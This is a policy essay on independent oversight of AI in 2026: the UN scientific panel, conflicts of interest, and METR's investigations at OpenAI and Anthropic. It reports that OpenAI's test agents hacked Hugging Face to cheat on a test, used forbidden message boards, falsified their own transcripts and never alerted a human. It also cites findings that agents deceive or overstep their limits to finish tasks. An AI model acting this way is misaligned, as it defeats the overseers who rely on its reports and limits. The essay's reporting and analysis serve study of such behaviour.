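Waiting to publish can make findings about AI outdated in a way that it doesn't in biology. A protein keeps its shape while a scientist refines the measurement, but the length of task that AI agents could complete at least tripled in the year before the 2026 edition. If it tripled at a steady rate, a figure that spent six months in review would be about 40% too low on the day of publication, so the time spent on careful review can itself make a report wrong.

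The genomics groups suggest a way to limit both problems. An institute could release its measurements as soon as it has checked them and write the interpretation later, and it could stop rewarding staff for being first. Bengio's team is already closer to a genomics group than most think tanks are, because it has guaranteed money and little to gain from beating a rival. But it still has deadlines, which can cut checking short just as competition can. The organisers planned to showcase the 2026 edition at a summit in India that month.

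### Forty scientists for the UN

The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

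The panel works faster than Bengio's other team. It first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, with a full one due in 2027 (UN, 2026). A flyingpenguin blog post, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, objects that the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos relied on two Anthropic pages and a post by a company in Anthropic's testing programme. In June, Epoch AI had published an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. With a few more weeks, the panel might have been able to include this review.

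The panel released its first short brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described the brief as an "advance unedited version", published in time for a gathering of world leaders. The press release showed signs of hurry, printing one panel member's sentence twice. But the panel took care over the substance, separating what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

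Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times, a British news outlet, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on precautions where necessary, such as having a member step aside from a decision. An acknowledged conflict therefore doesn't prove that the rules failed. The UN may have known about the ties and dealt with them, or it may have learned of them from a reporter. It could show which by publishing the declarations and saying who stepped aside from which decisions.

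Ties of this kind are hard to avoid in AI safety. The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, so many researchers who have taken safety grants have an indirect link to the company. It is also unclear which way such a link would push the panel. A brief that embarrassed OpenAI might please a donor with Anthropic shares but not one with OpenAI shares. A donor who feared AI might want a loud warning regardless of the effect on their shares.

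The European Union's scientific panel on AI is stricter and excludes anyone who works for a company that provides AI models or has a contract with one. That would remove the most obvious conflicts, but it would still allow experts with grants from the company's investors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a looser rule for the UN panel, with a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group and a separate council through which companies could also advise.

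The UN panel's funding is also only partly public. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* notes that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each had given.

Kahl is mainly concerned with how Bengio's many roles interact. In 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of a British research fund, which later awarded a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. A minister told the House of Lords that the board had no say in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing, and each appointment makes sense on its own. But Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and now co-chairs the UN panel, so if both reach the same conclusion, the second adds less confirmation than it would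 if the two were independent, as readers may assume.

### Slow, vetoed or vague

Critics of expert panels usually point to the slow pace of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for many proposals on AI. The IPCC produced six assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). The International AI Safety Report also takes more than a hundred people many months. However, the September brief came out about two months after the incident it described, so a standing panel can be quick if it keeps to one question and accepts less editing.

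Governments also approve the summary of each of the climate panel's assessments line by line, which Tech Policy Press calls the panel's sharpest independence problem. A government that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others soften it. But governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved.

Neither AI body gives governments this veto. The UN says that it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, and the experts whom governments nominate to Bengio's advisory panel can only comment. But governments can also more easily ignore a report that they didn't help to word. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report lists China among the countries that nominated experts, but not the United States, where the companies that make the leading models are based.

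The UN panel's freedom may also be less secure than it looks. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not set out how it would make its rules. The climate panel's member states decide its rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. Until the AI panel settles its own rules, outsiders can't tell what happens when its members disagree.

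The remaining complaint is that a large group will agree only on statements too weak to be useful. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the panel's preliminary report dwells on what AI systems can do and so obscures the companies that build them, and that warnings of catastrophe serve as free advertising for the industry. The criticism about obscuring companies fits the September brief less well, because the brief concerned a named company's agents and found that somebody had neglected basic security. The brief also made a strong claim, that the traditional model of safeguards is "unravelling".

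Reports can keep disagreement from weakening their text in several ways. The climate panel ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability and prints alternative interpretations. According to Bommasani, it also attaches dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. The rules of Bengio's report similarly allow footnotes for dissent. Recording dissent matters because a minority may later turn out to be right.

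The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls it plausible that by 2030 progress in AI could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Nobody could object to that wording, and nothing that has happened since could have contradicted it, but a minister planning safeguards learns little from it. Bengio and colleagues also drew on research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts. If those forecasts come with probabilities and dates, readers will eventually be able to score them as they scored the tournament's.

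## Outside investigators at AI companies

International panels work mostly from what AI companies publish. Finding out what happened inside a company requires access, and so far the companies have chosen who gets it. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an AI testing nonprofit. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, took part on a contract with METR and has since joined its staff.

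METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the team spent six days there over three visits. The team could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. It also could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it worked from what OpenAI provided. OpenAI first gave it about 80 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. By the end the team had about 1,300 transcripts, plus the contents of a message board that the agents had used without permission. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

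An investigator in this position needs to know whether the company has handed over everything relevant. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to agents in the 285 or so transcripts it had by then. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, put the traceable share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to see about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The team then traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably another six to an agent in the set. With a sample of 100, the set could still be missing the agents behind about 5% of the messages.

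This check is the best part of the design, because the team did not have to take OpenAI's word that the data were nearly complete. It also shows the value of a short delay. Before the second visit, METR offered to publish with incomplete data if it could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted. The team learned only during the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found this in about 7% of them, all small tests. Publication came less than three weeks after the draft that followed the second visit.

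The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how a program would mark their test so that they could cheat on it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A handful briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

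### What the team could not check

The day before the two sides agreed on terms, METR published a description of what an investigation of this kind could cover. The agreement kept six of METR's questions. It dropped whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. A minister who wanted to know whether this could happen again would mostly need answers to the questions that were left out.

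OpenAI influenced the scope of the investigation without paying anyone. It added a seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team found that it had, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as set, which pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding is probably right and useful, but of the seven questions, this was the most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although it had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

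The amount of material caused some of the investigation's limits. Three people could not have read the transcripts unaided in six days, so without AI agents the investigation would have had to be much longer or much narrower. The agents read most of the material and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the team took time to notice. One agent missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another described a disguised attack on Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. The team also ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour but had no time to use much of the output from three of them.

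OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text before publication. METR kept the right to describe the terms and to say whether the removals had left out anything important. It reported that nothing important was missing beyond the gaps it marked. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the team paraphrased others.

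OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. METR wrote in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims. This is a mild form of the self-censorship that nuclear analysts described to Egeland and Pelopidas, and it happened even though METR had refused the company's money. Few think tanks would disclose as much, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

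OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work by METR and Redwood as a "third-party assessment" that informed OpenAI's own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication, so METR's findings are not an endorsement of it.

### Who paid

OpenAI paid METR no fee but supplied credits for running its models. The team used about $400,000 worth in six days, more than five times the average cash grant in OpenAI's programme for think tanks. METR can't pay salaries with credits, but the team could not have analysed the transcripts without them.

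METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access. Its rule on employee gifts used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees below senior level if these made up less than half of its funding. She named such gifts, along with the free access, as examples of conflicting incentives.

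METR has many funders. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* notes that by August 2026 METR had reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's funding rules evidently don't exclude investors in AI companies, since its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic.

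Redwood depends more on one source. Coefficient Giving, one of whose main donors has also invested in Anthropic, has given Redwood a grant of more than $36 million, TNW reported. Coefficient Giving had earlier given it $9.42 million in general support under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The main strength of the arrangement is that neither nonprofit would have lost income by offending OpenAI.

An evaluator that a company pays has more to lose than an unpaid one. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI for the FrontierMath benchmark kept Epoch from naming OpenAI as its sponsor for weeks. Payment need not ruin an assessment, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But the law sets rules for auditors' independence, while an AI evaluator has only its contract and reputation to protect its own. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check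 key findings about the attack. Their work went into OpenAI's report, while METR and Redwood published theirs under their own names.

Government institutes need neither fees nor donations, but they compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's hiring depended partly on fundraising because of the "skyrocketing" pay those companies offered. Institutes that pay civil service salaries probably find it even harder to attract and keep good people. Governments already buy some of this expertise from outside. The European AI Office pays METR to help assess the risk of losing control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute also funds METR.

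### A result that few expected

METR has had one good test of its willingness to publish awkward findings, when it found evidence that AI coding tools slowed people down. Many of its supporters fear that AI is advancing fast, and the AI companies that give it access sell such tools, so neither group had much reason to hope for this result.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before the draw, they predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.

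| | Change in time per task when programmers could use AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
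| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Experts who had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks expected it to be more useful here than it was. The programmers still misjudged its effect on their speed after doing the work, which casts doubt on any survey that relies on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

A surprising finding attracts publicity, so METR also gained something by publishing this one. METR (2025) later explained that it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than "AI slows down developers". Becker and colleagues had cautioned that the result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would have the same effect.

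The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up in which METR (2026) studied 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Both ranges include the possibility of no change. METR called the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true gain was larger than it measured, and is redesigning the study.

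METR has been equally suspicious of its own staff's opinions. In a survey about AI at work, METR (2026) found that its employees gave lower estimates of AI's benefit than any other group, and suggested that the employees had the earlier trial in mind.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By November 2026 METR's findings were very different, though they concerned an AI company and used another measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier. METR's staff spent far longer inside Anthropic to make this estimate than they had spent at OpenAI.

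| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three people for six days | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks |
| Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | About fifteen |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | None, but free model access |
| Important evidence that the company removed | None, beyond the gaps METR marked | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

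Anthropic's cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reduced what readers could learn, though not what METR itself learned. METR explained that Anthropic made the cuts to avoid helping other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But the deeper an investigator looks, the more of its findings are likely to be trade secrets.

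Outsiders can still argue about the public part. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) attributed the estimate to "an independent monitoring group". METR does not depend on Anthropic for money, but readers who want to check its reasoning depend on what Anthropic let it publish.

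The access does not seem to have made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR eleven weeks of access that August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Neither critique called for Anthropic to stop anything, and nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator that did.

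Access also seems to make the analysis better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, published in May, of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company to cheat on a test. The attack fits METR's findings, but it is only one case, and METR had not given a probability for such an event. Still, an analyst who relied on the companies' announcements would have had less evidence.

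### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Ties this close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

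Gyges is right that this is not banking supervision, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But Amodei made the promise in public, so breaking it would be embarrassing, and METR would be free to say that it had lost access. This protection works only against what outsiders can see, which is also the weakness in James McGann's argument that reputation keeps think tanks honest. A company that wanted less scrutiny could let the investigators stay but narrow the questions, release data slowly or cut more of the text. METR publishes the terms, which makes such changes easier to notice but not easier to prevent.

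Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but an evaluator that works with the company's data, on models it supplies for free, cannot fully meet the operational one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to quietly shut out one critic, but they would all still need its permission.

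A company could give up some of this control by agreeing to terms before anything goes wrong. METR and OpenAI agreed on their seven questions on 29 July, more than two weeks after the period under study. By then OpenAI had begun its own investigation and had a better idea than METR of which questions would be awkward. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, does not have to negotiate its questions with the airline because the law entitles it to the evidence.

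Even with legal powers, AI investigators would still have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after the OpenAI investigation, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. Companies do not make standard, falsifiable claims about safety, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An investigator of AI agents first has to decide what a safe agent would have done, whereas a crash investigator can compare a failed part with its specification.
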